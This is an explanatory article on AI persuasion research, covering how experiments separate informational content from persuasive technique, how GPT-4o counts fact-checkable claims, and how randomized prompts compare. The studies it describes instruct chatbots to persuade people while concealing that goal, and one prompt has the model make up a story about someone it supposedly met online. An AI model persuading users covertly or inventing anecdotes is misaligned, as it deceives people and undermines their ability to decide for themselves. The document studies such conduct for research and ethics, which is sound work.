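# Separating information from persuasive technique in AI persuasion experiments

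## The question and the basic experiment

AI persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what a person believes or supports. Researchers have run many such experiments since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, on topics including vaccination, carbon taxes, election candidates, charitable giving and conspiracy theories. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) surveyed this work in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* and found that these systems have often matched human persuaders and sometimes beaten them.

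How the systems persuade people is a separate question. A chatbot can give a person facts she did not have, but it can also flatter her, tell her a story or appeal to her moral convictions, often in the same paragraph. When her opinion changes, the experimenter sees only the change and needs a more elaborate design to find out what caused it.

### An invented reply, taken apart

Suppose a town council wants to cut the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. A resident tells a chatbot that she opposes the plan because it will lengthen her drive to work. The chatbot, instructed to argue for the plan, replies with the six sentences below. The town, the numbers and the child are made up.

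| Sentence in the reply | Informational content | Persuasive technique |
|---|---|---|
| "You have obviously thought about this more than most people." | None | Praise |
| "The next town lowered its limit two years ago, and serious injuries on its roads fell from 41 a year to 29." | Two claims | Little or none |
| "Since you mention your commute: the average car trip there became 50 seconds longer." | One claim | Tailoring to her objection |
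| "Twelve fewer serious injuries a year, for less than a minute a trip, is a good trade." | An argument resting on the earlier claims | Little or none |
| "A decent town does not ask its children to gamble with their lives on the way to school." | Nothing anyone could check | Moral appeal |
| "Last spring a car doing 48 hit nine-year-old Ella outside the library, and her surgeon said that at 30 she would probably have walked away." | Several claims | Storytelling |

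*Informational content* means the facts, evidence and arguments that a message supplies, whether or not they are true. *Persuasive technique* means a way of presenting a case to increase its effect, such as storytelling, moral appeals or building rapport. The praise is pure technique and the injury figures are close to pure information, but the sentence about Ella is both. It reports a collision, a speed and a medical opinion through a story about a child, so removing the story would also remove those facts. The sentence about the commute is mixed in another way, since the chatbot supplies that fact only because of what the resident wrote.

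The sentence about the trade-off raises a smaller difficulty. Researchers usually measure information by counting *fact-checkable claims*, which are statements that can be checked against evidence. Weighing injuries against minutes is an argument, so it counts as informational content, but it can't be fact-checked. A count of claims therefore measures only part of a message's informational content.

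### The basic experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used the standard design in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a treatment group or a control group. People in the treatment group talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again.

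The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp) of the scale. If the treated group finishes at 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 pp, close to the 9.4 pp average that Hackenburg and colleagues report. The same effect could come from everybody shifting a little or from a few people shifting a long way, so it does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides.

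The experiment needs a control group, even though each person has already given a rating before the conversation, because people do not answer the same question identically twice. They reconsider, or misremember where they put the slider. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so these changes should affect both groups equally and cancel out. Researchers can still use the first rating to adjust for where each person began, which makes the estimate more precise.

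In some experiments, the control group chats with the same model about a neutral subject. This rules out the explanation that a pleasant chat with a machine makes people more agreeable about everything. Dropout can also bias the comparison, because random assignment keeps the groups comparable only while people stay in the study. In the British experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment, at somewhat different rates across versions of the treatment. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this affected their findings by filling in each missing answer with the person's earlier rating, and their main results held.

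This yields one number for a whole conversation, so researchers have to vary the conversation itself to measure what each part contributes. Each randomly assigned version of the treatment, for example one model with one set of instructions, is a *condition*, and a *factorial design* randomizes several features independently of one another. For example, one of the British experiments varied two features of open-source models independently, which made four conditions. The first feature was whether the model was trained further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier study. The second was whether it was paired with a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts which of at least twelve candidate replies will persuade most and picks that one.

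The reward model added 2.32 pp, averaged over models with and without the extra training. The extra training added 0.26 pp, too little to distinguish from zero, and the researchers found no sign that either feature changed the effect of the other. If they had compared only a plain model with one that had both features, they would have seen a gain of about 2.5 pp and could not have told which feature produced it.

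The method works best when a researcher can switch each feature on and off without changing the others. An extra piece of software is easy to isolate, but storytelling isn't, because a chatbot instructed to tell a story about Ella will also change which facts it gives and how many.

### Two older expectations

Psychologists had theories about facts and technique in persuasion long before chatbots. The most influential is the elaboration likelihood model (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986). It distinguishes a *central route*, on which a person thinks carefully about the merits of the arguments, from a *peripheral route*, on which a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert speaker, changes the person's attitude without much scrutiny of the arguments. Theories of this kind are called dual-process theories, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) wrote that two of them had inspired most persuasion research.

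Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, tested the idea with a factorial design. They showed 160 undergraduates a magazine advertisement for a fictitious disposable razor, with either strong or weak arguments and either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Half the students expected to choose a razor to take home, which gave them a reason to care about the advertisement. The others expected to choose a different product. Argument quality had a larger effect on the students who expected to choose a razor, while the celebrities had a larger effect on the others.

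The theory therefore predicts that technique becomes more effective relative to argument as attention and motivation fall, not that it always works better. Participants in the AI experiments are paid and have to type replies to what they read, so Petty and Cacioppo would expect arguments to do well under these conditions.

An earlier experiment by Petty and colleagues, with a shampoo advertisement, had the same problem as the story about Ella. Attractive endorsers worked equally well on students who cared about the product and on those who did not. The researchers later suspected that the endorsers' hair had served as evidence for the shampoo as well as making the advertisement attractive. They chose celebrities for the razor study because an endorser's fame has no bearing on how well a razor shaves.

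In their diagram of the two routes, Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments among the peripheral cues. A long list of facts can impress a reader by its length alone, even if the reader evaluates none of them. A correlation between the number of claims and attitude change would therefore not by itself show that people had weighed the claims.

According to theories of *motivated reasoning*, facts are less persuasive because people often want to reach a particular conclusion and interpret new evidence to fit it. Some versions predict *backlash*, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it. If backlash were the normal response, citing statistics would not help a chatbot persuade someone who disagreed, and any success would have to come from bypassing that person's resistance.

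In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) draws on a series of randomized experiments to argue the opposite, that nearly everyone moves a little in the direction of the information they receive, whatever their politics, and that backlash is rare or nonexistent. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. In an online sample, support for the tax on a scale from 1 to 7 rose by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among policy professionals, it rose by 0.52 and 0.29. The effects were not strictly parallel, since they were about twice as large among Republicans, and the smallest is too uncertain to rule out zero, but average support did not fall in any group. Effects of this kind are usually small, around five percentage points, and they shrink to between a third and a half of their original size within ten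 days.

In the 2021 draft of the book, Coppock defines persuasive information as facts and arguments meant to move an attitude in a particular direction. He distinguishes it from group cues, such as being told that Republicans in Congress support a bill, but acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear because many messages contain both. The flat-tax article is one example, since it identified its author as a Republican.

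Language models may also use different persuasive techniques by default than humans do. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with chatbots, found that people relied on emotion, social testimony and pressure to conform, while the models used mostly logic, evidence and structured reasoning. Compliments were the only technique both used at similar rates.

### The experiment that raised the question for AI

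Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that people keep believing conspiracy theories because they have never met counterevidence that addressed their own reasons. Many psychologists hold instead that such beliefs satisfy needs for certainty, control or uniqueness, and that counterevidence therefore does not change them. For this reason, conspiracy theories looked like the hardest beliefs to change with facts.

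The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, across two studies. Each participant described the theory in her own words, along with the evidence that convinced her. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated her confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. She then had a three-round conversation with the model, which lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The model argued against her theory if she was in the treatment group, while in the control group it discussed the American medical system, the merits of cats and dogs, or her experiences with firefighters.

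In the treated groups, belief fell by 21 percent of its starting level in the first study and 19 percent in the second, compared with 1 and 3 percent in the control groups. Relative to the controls, the conversations lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points on the scale. In the first study, 27 percent of the treated believers ended below the midpoint, compared with 2 percent of the controls. The researchers contacted that study's participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change from the level right after the conversation. Even assuming that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. This persistence is remarkable given the rapid fading that Coppock describes.

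Costello and colleagues attribute the result to evidence, and its durability does fit the central route, but their design could not establish that evidence was the cause. The model received each participant's own reasons as the opening message, along with their confidence rating, and was instructed to persuade them "very effectively" in simple language. Every treated believer therefore got facts, tailoring and whatever courtesy the model showed together. The neutral conversations rule out an effect of simply chatting with a polite machine, but they cannot show whether patience with a believer's doubts made the facts easier to accept. The researchers call each conversation "an admixture of rational argumentation and social cues". Their analysis of the transcripts suggests that the conversations centred on factual argument, but factual argument could have been the most common element without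 being the one that changed minds.

In MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), Pennycook says that evidence matters more than the team had thought, provided it relates to what people actually believe. Later work addressed whether evidence would work without relating to those beliefs, and whether courtesy would work without evidence. This work included a debunking experiment with eight arms that separated these ingredients.

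### Why the split matters

Much of the interest in the question is ethical. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into two kinds. *Rational persuasion* supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for herself. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them.

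The case for restricting chatbots is stronger if they persuade mainly by exploiting people's weaknesses than if they persuade mainly by supplying reasons, as a well-read friend might. The remedy also depends on how they persuade. A rule against manipulative techniques would do little about a chatbot that wins arguments by citing many dubious statistics, and fact-checking would do little about flattery.

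The distinction between information and technique is different from the one between rational persuasion and manipulation. A story can make a real danger vivid without deceiving anybody, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion has a proper place in sound reasoning. They also admit that their own distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body.

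"Informational" does not mean "true" either. In a thought experiment from Coppock's 2019 draft, an uncle argues for a border wall at Thanksgiving dinner, citing half-remembered crime statistics. His case for tighter border security counts as persuasive information whether or not it is accurate, and it raises a progressive relative's support for other border measures from 20 to 25 out of 100, even though she comes to like him much less. Hackenburg and colleagues also count claims regardless of accuracy, which matters more because inaccurate claims can persuade too. If the chatbot had invented the injury figures in the speed-limit reply, the resident would have been deceived, but the claim count would be the same.

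## Measuring how much information a conversation contains

Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, because reading them all by hand would have been impractical. One model extracted the claims and another scored their accuracy. The researchers call the number of claims per conversation *information density*, but it is a count rather than a rate per word, so a chatbot can raise it by talking for longer.

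### Extracting and scoring the claims

OpenAI's GPT-4o read each chatbot message separately and listed every fact-checkable claim in it. Its instructions excluded obvious statements and common knowledge. They also required each claim to make sense on its own, so GPT-4o had to rewrite a sentence like "the proposal would save £2 billion" to name the proposal, the country and the period.

This produced 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, or about 0.7 per message, so at least three messages in ten contained no claims. A conversation's count is the total across its messages, and the average conversation had 5.6 claims. Since GPT-4o processed each message separately, a statistic that the chatbot repeated later in the conversation could be counted twice.

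A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). It had to cite sources and briefly justify each score. The researchers treated scores above 50 as accurate, so a claim that scored 51 counts the same as one that scored 100. They repeated the accuracy analysis with the full scale and found much the same pattern. Information density includes inaccurate claims, so the scores do not affect it.

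### Comparing the models with professional fact-checkers

To test the procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to each count the claims in the same 198 chatbot messages and score their accuracy. The researchers chose messages whose claim counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10 and whose average accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100. They then averaged the two fact-checkers' answers and compared them with the models' answers. The correlation was 0.87 for the counts and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly.

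The study's supplement shows that the two professional fact-checkers did not fully agree. Their claim counts correlated at 0.78 and their accuracy scores at 0.67. GPT-4o's claim counts correlated at 0.93 with one fact-checker's, which is higher than the correlation between the two fact-checkers, but at only 0.69 with the other's. Some of the disagreement probably arises because even professionals have no common rule for where one claim ends and the next begins.

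The main limit of this test is that all 198 messages came from a single model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in one part of the first experiment. The test gives no direct evidence about how well the extraction works on text from the study's other models, which ranged from small open-source ones to xAI's Grok-3. GPT-4o also did the extraction, and it may extract claims more easily from its own text than from text by other models.

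The correlation for counts may overstate the procedure's accuracy for another reason. Correlations tend to be higher when the items differ a lot, and messages with 0 to 10 claims differ much more than ordinary ones, which average 0.7. A uniform error also doesn't lower a correlation. It would have been 1 even if GPT-4o had found exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message.

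### Counting one passage

The difficulty of deciding what counts as one claim shows up even in a short text. Suppose the chatbot that is arguing for the lower speed limit writes these 62 words:

> The next town lowered its limit to 30 two years ago, and serious injuries fell from 41 a year to 29. Slower cars are easier to stop. The new signs cost 40,000 euros, which the county paid, and in a March survey 61 percent of residents wanted to keep the limit. Surely a minute of your morning is worth a child's life.

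The second sentence is common knowledge and the last is a value judgement, so neither adds to the count. The other two are compound sentences, so how much they add depends on how finely the counter splits them.

| Sentence | Whole sentences | Main statements | Smallest checkable parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit and injuries | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Slower cars | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signs and survey | 1 | 2 | 3 |
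| A minute and a child's life | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **6** |

The first sentence contains two main statements, one about the lower limit and one about the fall in injuries. Its smallest checkable parts are the limit, the earlier figure of 41 and the later figure of 29, because each could be wrong on its own. In the third sentence, the smallest parts are the cost, who paid it and the survey result.

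Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o no explicit rule for splitting sentences. They asked for all claims "in their most complete form", which favours keeping related details together, but left GPT-4o to determine how much detail to group into each claim.

How finely a counter splits text into claims affects only the unit of measurement, provided it splits every text equally finely. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim is associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. If GPT-4o had split every conversation into twice as many claims, the estimate would have been 0.15 pp per claim, with the same correlation. Splitting that varies with writing style is a bigger problem. A model asked for evidence may write short sentences with one figure in each, while a model asked for a story may put the same figures into one long sentence. The first model would then appear to supply more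 information even if the reader learned the same facts from both.

### What the count leaves out

A claim about when the town built its library would count as much as one about injuries, even though it has no bearing on the speed limit. The count also doesn't reflect what the listener already knew. GPT-4o leaves out common knowledge, but injury figures that a resident read in last week's newspaper would still add to the total, even though the resident learns nothing from hearing them again.

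The count also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Injuries in the next town might have fallen because of a new bypass, or because the year before the change was unusually bad. A before-and-after comparison from one town is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison of fifty towns with and without the lower limit, but each could count as a single claim.

Longer conversations tend to contain more claims, so the count partly reflects how long a person chose to stay. But length does not explain all the differences between prompts. The *information prompt*, an instruction to persuade with many facts and much evidence, produced the most claims. Yet in the third experiment, its conversations averaged about 6.5 chatbot messages, compared with 7.7 for a prompt to listen first and argue later.

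### Other measures of information

Researchers can measure information in several other ways, and each has a different weakness.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | How many checkable statements a person received | Rises with length and depends on how sentences are split |
| Claims per word | How tightly the claims are packed | Can be high for a two-line message that says very little |
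| Accurate claims only | How many true statements a person received | Leaves out false claims that may also persuade, and adds errors in the accuracy scores |
| Word count | How much text a person received | Includes praise and padding |
| Reports of having learned something | How much seemed new to the person | Being persuaded may raise the rating |
| Rated argument strength | How good the reasoning seemed | Close to asking whether the person was persuaded |

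These measures can rank the same conversations in opposite orders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders such as championship debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to replies of human length, it wrote 55 words per reply and made about 12 claims per conversation. Conversations lasted about six and a half turns in both cases, so the unrestricted AI made roughly 2 claims per 100 words and the restricted AI made more than 3. The restricted AI was therefore more informative by claims per word, but it persuaded people less.

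In the same study, the total number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers included both in one model.

Participants' own reports avoid the problem of splitting sentences. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the British experiments to rate, after the conversation, how far they agreed with "I feel like I learned a lot", from 0 to 100. They were concerned that both GPT-4o and the human fact-checkers might count claims differently depending on writing style, so they repeated their analyses with this rating in place of the claim count. The results were substantively the same.

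That is useful support because participants' ratings don't share the errors of a claim extractor. But the ratings have errors of their own, which the order of the questionnaire may have made worse. Before people rated the conversation, the survey showed them their scores from before and after it and asked them to explain any difference. People who had just written down why they changed their minds had an obvious reason to agree that they learned a lot.

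The rating and the count also gave different results in one comparison between models. When the models had prompts other than the information prompt, Grok-3 made about ten more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants' agreement that they had learned a lot was 0.4 points higher with Grok-3, and persuasion was 0.5 pp higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. In this comparison, how much people felt they had learned predicted persuasion better than the number of claims did. People may not have absorbed Grok-3's additional claims. GPT-4o may also split Grok-3's writing into smaller claims than it does other models' writing. The test with the fact-checkers could not have revealed this because it included none of Grok-3's messages.

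How much people feel they have learned can also differ from how much they actually learned. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. A short quiz on the facts before and after the conversation would measure learning more directly.

### Measuring technique

Technique is harder to count than information because a story or a compliment has no natural unit. The simplest solution is to record which technique the researchers told the model to use. In the British experiments, a computer randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation, so the researchers knew which prompt each conversation used.

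However, the label describes the model's instructions, which the model may not follow. A chatbot prompted to tell stories might recite statistics instead. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from 0 to 100 on how much they used each strategy. For every prompt, the prompted strategy received the highest average rating, so the models followed their prompts at least partly. No people checked these ratings, and the researchers warn that using one AI to evaluate another may be circular.

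The storytelling prompt also tells the model to work relevant facts into its stories, so even a model that follows it perfectly will mix technique with information, as in the story about Ella.

Another approach is to have people or models code the transcripts by marking each strategy they find. This measures what the chatbot actually wrote. *Spontaneous Persuasion*, an audit of everyday chatbot conversations, used a list of 40 strategies. Two expert annotators coded 53 responses independently, then discussed their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.85 when they pooled all the decisions, but 0.60 when they averaged it across strategies. Common strategies dominate the pooled figure, so the annotators probably agreed less about the rare ones. The researchers then tested three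 models against the annotators' labels and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to code the rest.

Another problem with coding is that the categories overlap with each other and with information. The 40 strategies include logical appeal, which appeared in 69 percent of the chatbots' turns, and evidence-based persuasion. In the audit's opening example, a chatbot tells a depressed student that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40 percent. The first statement counts as *social proof*, a technique that points to what other people do or experience, and the second as evidence-based persuasion. Both are also fact-checkable claims, so a researcher who compared the effect of technique, coded in this way, with the effect of the number of claims would be counting the same sentences in both measures.

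Researchers who use a broad list of strategies can also find persuasive technique in nearly every chatbot turn. In the audit, all but three of 7,657 turns contained at least one strategy. Knowing that a conversation contains some technique is therefore uninformative, so researchers have to ask which techniques it contains and how much of each.

Finally, researchers can ask participants which techniques they noticed, but a person who was persuaded may rate everything about the conversation highly. In the last experiment in the study of expert persuaders, an AI and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to donate to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They then asked participants two questions about each of seven possible reasons for giving. Participants rated the AI above the fundraisers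 on all 14 questions.

The AI was instructed to use facts about what a donation achieves, and it scored 10 points higher than the fundraisers on that strategy. The largest gap, 15 points, was on helping people form a specific plan to give. The AI may have done several things well, but the researchers caution that its uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Such ratings can't establish which technique convinced people.

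### How random error shrinks an effect

None of these measures is exact, and even errors that cancel out on average can distort a result. Suppose each claim adds 0.30 pp of persuasion. Half the conversations contain 5 claims and half contain 15, so their true effects are 1.5 and 4.5 pp. The counter is always wrong by 5 claims and is equally likely to count too many or too few. This gives four groups of conversations of equal size.

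| True claims | Recorded claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 pp |
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 pp |
| 15 | 10 | 4.5 pp |
| 15 | 20 | 4.5 pp |

A researcher sees only the recorded number of claims. Conversations with 0 recorded claims have an effect of 1.5 pp, and those with 20 have an effect of 4.5 pp. Of those with 10, half have an effect of 1.5 pp and half 4.5 pp, for an average of 3 pp. The effect therefore appears to rise by 3 pp over 20 claims, or 0.15 pp per claim, which is half the true figure. The estimate is too low because the errors widen the range of recorded counts without changing anyone's attitude, so the same difference in effect is spread over more claims.

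The general rule, for errors that are unrelated to the true count, is

estimated effect per claim = true effect per claim × V<sub>true</sub> / (V<sub>true</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>),

where V<sub>true</sub> is the variance of the true counts and V<sub>error</sub> is the variance of the errors. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here both variances are 25, so the fraction is one half.

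The British test suggests a smaller error. If the fact-checkers' averaged counts were exactly right, a correlation of 0.87 would make the fraction 0.87², or about 0.76, and a true effect of 0.30 pp would appear as about 0.23. This estimate is rough because the fact-checkers also made errors and the test used single messages instead of whole conversations.

Comparing averages for randomly assigned prompts largely avoids the problem. Suppose one prompt produced all the 5-claim conversations and another produced all the 15-claim ones. The errors cancel within each prompt, so the recorded averages are 5 and 15, and the difference of 3 pp over 10 claims gives the correct 0.30 pp per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated their own figure this way, using a statistical model that also corrects for the remaining uncertainty in each prompt's average claim count and average attitude.

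Averaging does not remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If the counter splits the sentences of the fact-heavy prompt too finely and records an average of 20 claims instead of 15, the estimate falls to 0.20 pp. If it splits them too coarsely and records 10, the estimate rises to 0.60 pp. So it matters whether the extraction works equally well on different styles of writing.

Random error can also bias a comparison between information and technique. A computer counts words exactly and GPT-4o counts claims fairly well, but even expert annotators often disagree about rare techniques. When researchers put these measures in the same statistical model, it tends to underestimate the effects of the noisier ones. A technique could therefore appear ineffective partly because coders often fail to recognise it. Randomly assigning techniques removes this source of error because researchers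 know which technique they asked for, but the technique will still look weaker if the language model only partly follows its prompt.

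## Assigning persuasion techniques at random

A researcher who codes transcripts learns which techniques a chatbot used, but not how the same people would have responded to different ones. Chatbots adapt to the people they talk to. If a model tells stories mostly to people who seem bored, and bored people are hard to persuade, storytelling will look weak in the transcripts even if it helps. Random assignment avoids this problem because a computer picks the technique before the conversation starts, so the choice doesn't depend on the person.

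Hackenburg and colleagues assigned techniques this way in all three of their British experiments, together with several other features.

| Experiment | Responses | Models | Randomized besides model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | 13, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o | Conversation or single message, personalization |
| Second, March to April 2025 | 27,605 | Two Llama 3.1 models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Extra training, reward model, personalization |
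| Third, April to May 2025 | 19,812 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | Conversation or single message, reward model, personalization |

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and how many it has is a rough measure of its size.

Most people in the first experiment had two conversations. The first was about one of ten policies, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The second was always with GPT-4o, about a policy from a list of 697 others that the later experiments also used. The researchers could therefore compare techniques in four sets of conversations.

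In the third experiment, a participant had an 80 percent chance of talking to one of the three OpenAI models about a policy and a 10 percent chance of talking to Grok-3. The remaining 10 percent was split evenly between reading a single persuasive message and having a neutral chat about a subject like cats or iPhones. For the persuasive conversations, the computer also chose at random whether to use the reward model, whether to use data about the participant, and which of eight prompts to give the model. Because this was a factorial design, every prompt had about the same mix of models and people. The one exception was in the second experiment, where the models with extra training received none of the eight prompts.

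The 76,977 responses came from only 42,357 people. Hackenburg and colleagues call all 76,977 "participants" in their July 2025 preprint and in the published article, though the article's methods section also gives the number of separate accounts. About 45 percent of the responses must have come from people who had already been in an earlier experiment. They were randomly assigned again each time, so the comparison between prompts is still fair. But the researchers ended each experiment by explaining that they had designed the model to argue persuasively. Many people in the later experiments therefore knew the chatbot was designed to persuade them, and they may have reacted differently from newcomers.

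### The eight prompts

Every persuasive conversation used the same opening instructions. The model had to persuade the user to support a given policy, push for even stronger support if the user already agreed, and avoid revealing this goal. One of eight further instructions followed.

| Prompt | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Lead with the strongest evidence, favour facts the person probably doesn't know, cite studies and experts, build a logical case |
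| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, reflect the answers back, and offer evidence or anecdotes only after understanding the person's view |
| Storytelling | Open with an emotional story about someone it had supposedly talked to online, and weave facts into the story |
| Norms | Show that the person's community, and authorities it respects, support the policy |
| Moral reframing | Find out which moral values the person holds and present the policy as a way to uphold them |
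| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument found in parliamentary debates, such as appeals to fairness, cost-benefit analysis and comparisons between countries, and rebut objections |
| Combined | Switch freely among the six strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as it can |

Hackenburg and colleagues compared each prompt with the basic prompt within each set of conversations, adjusting for people's first ratings. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

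| Prompt | First experiment, first conversation | First experiment, second conversation | Second experiment | Third experiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +1.41 | +2.65 | +2.05 | +2.81 | +2.29 |
| Combined | +1.29 | +0.86 | +1.73 | +1.87 | +1.37 |
| Debate | +1.97 | +1.11 | +0.72 | +1.16 | +1.26 |
| Norms | +0.54 | +0.21 | +0.32 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.64 | +0.75 | +0.32 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
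| Moral reframing | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 | −1.53 |

The last column is a weighted average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates. Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the *standard error*, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the information prompt, the standard errors were 0.48, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.47, so the average is

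(1.41/0.48² + 2.65/0.40² + 2.05/0.53² + 2.81/0.47²) / (1/0.48² + 1/0.40² + 1/0.53² + 1/0.47²) ≈ 2.29.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.84 to 2.75 pp. The combined prompt came second at 1.37 pp, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.81. All the averages have a margin of error of about 0.45 pp, so storytelling and norms were indistinguishable from the basic prompt, while moral reframing and deep canvassing were clearly worse.

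The combined prompt did worse than the information prompt in all four sets of conversations, even though it contained the same description of the information strategy. The models were free to use facts to argue throughout, but apparently didn't identify this as the most effective strategy. The much longer instructions may also have hurt their performance.

In the first set, however, the debate prompt had a slightly larger effect than the information prompt, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Most of those models were open-source, and some were very small. A model with half a billion parameters may not be able to produce much useful evidence when prompted for it.

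More capable models gained more from the information prompt. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5's effect was 10.5 pp on average with the other seven prompts and 15.5 pp with the information prompt. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the effect rose only from 8.5 to 10.4 pp.

But capability isn't the whole explanation either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a simple prompt with an information prompt on two American issues, the federal minimum wage and in-state tuition for undocumented students. The information prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT considerably less persuasive. The advantage of 2.29 pp is therefore an average over the models in the British study, and other models could give a different figure, or even a negative one.

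### Why the difference is not the effect of information

Compared with the control group, conversations had an effect of 10.60 pp with the information prompt and 8.34 pp with the basic prompt. The basic prompt named no strategy, yet its effect was 79 percent as large. These figures don't establish that information contributes only the 2.26 pp difference, or that everything else comes from technique or from the conversation itself.

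That would be a mistake, because the models also supplied information under the basic prompt. They made between 1.6 and 4.3 fact-checkable claims per conversation, depending on the set, and presumably gave arguments that weren't counted. They were also free to use flattery, stories or any other technique. The basic prompt is a useful baseline for comparing strategies, but it excludes neither information nor technique.

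Two invented breakdowns show how little the totals reveal. Both assume that the effects of information and technique simply add up.

| | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown A | 6.00 from information + 2.34 from technique | 9.00 from information + 1.60 from technique |
| Breakdown B | 2.00 from information + 6.34 from technique | 4.26 from information + 6.34 from technique |
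| Total in both cases | 8.34 | 10.60 |

Information accounts for 85 percent of the information prompt's effect in breakdown A and 40 percent in breakdown B, but the experiment would produce the same results under both.

The information prompt also changes more than the amount of information. It instructs the model to use analogies, break complex material into digestible pieces, answer common misconceptions and present everything "clearly and authoritatively", and it discourages emotional appeals. A resident who opposes the lower speed limit would get more injury statistics under this prompt, but also a more confident tone and perhaps fewer questions about her commute. If she changed her mind, any of these could have contributed.

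"Information" can mean different kinds of content. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also compared eight strategies, with one prompt for facts about an issue and another for evidence of what one person's action achieves.

The British experiments do establish the effect of the instruction. Their results are enough for choosing a prompt for one of these models if only attitudes right after the conversation matter. Explaining why the prompt worked requires more evidence, such as the link between claim counts and attitudes.

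### When a technique does badly

A low score for a technique could mean that the technique is weak or that the models performed it badly. Deep canvassing is the clearest example. It was designed for human canvassers, who went door to door in Broockman and Kalla's 2016 field experiment to reduce prejudice against transgender people. A canvasser can listen with visible interest, but the British participants were typing to a chatbot. They could also leave after two turns, and because the prompt told the model to ask about their views first, anyone who left early may have read little of its argument.

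Storytelling has a similar problem. The prompt described the model's strength as "communicating authentic personal experiences", which a chatbot doesn't have, so it had to make up someone it had met online. Participants had read in the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, so they had good reason to doubt such a story. The norms prompt told the model to begin by establishing that it and the user shared a community, which is also hard for a chatbot to do convincingly.

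GPT-4o's ratings of how closely the models followed their prompts don't settle this, because a model can ask many open questions without making anyone feel heard. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may see AI as less empathic than humans, and that their results do not show that these strategies are less effective in general.

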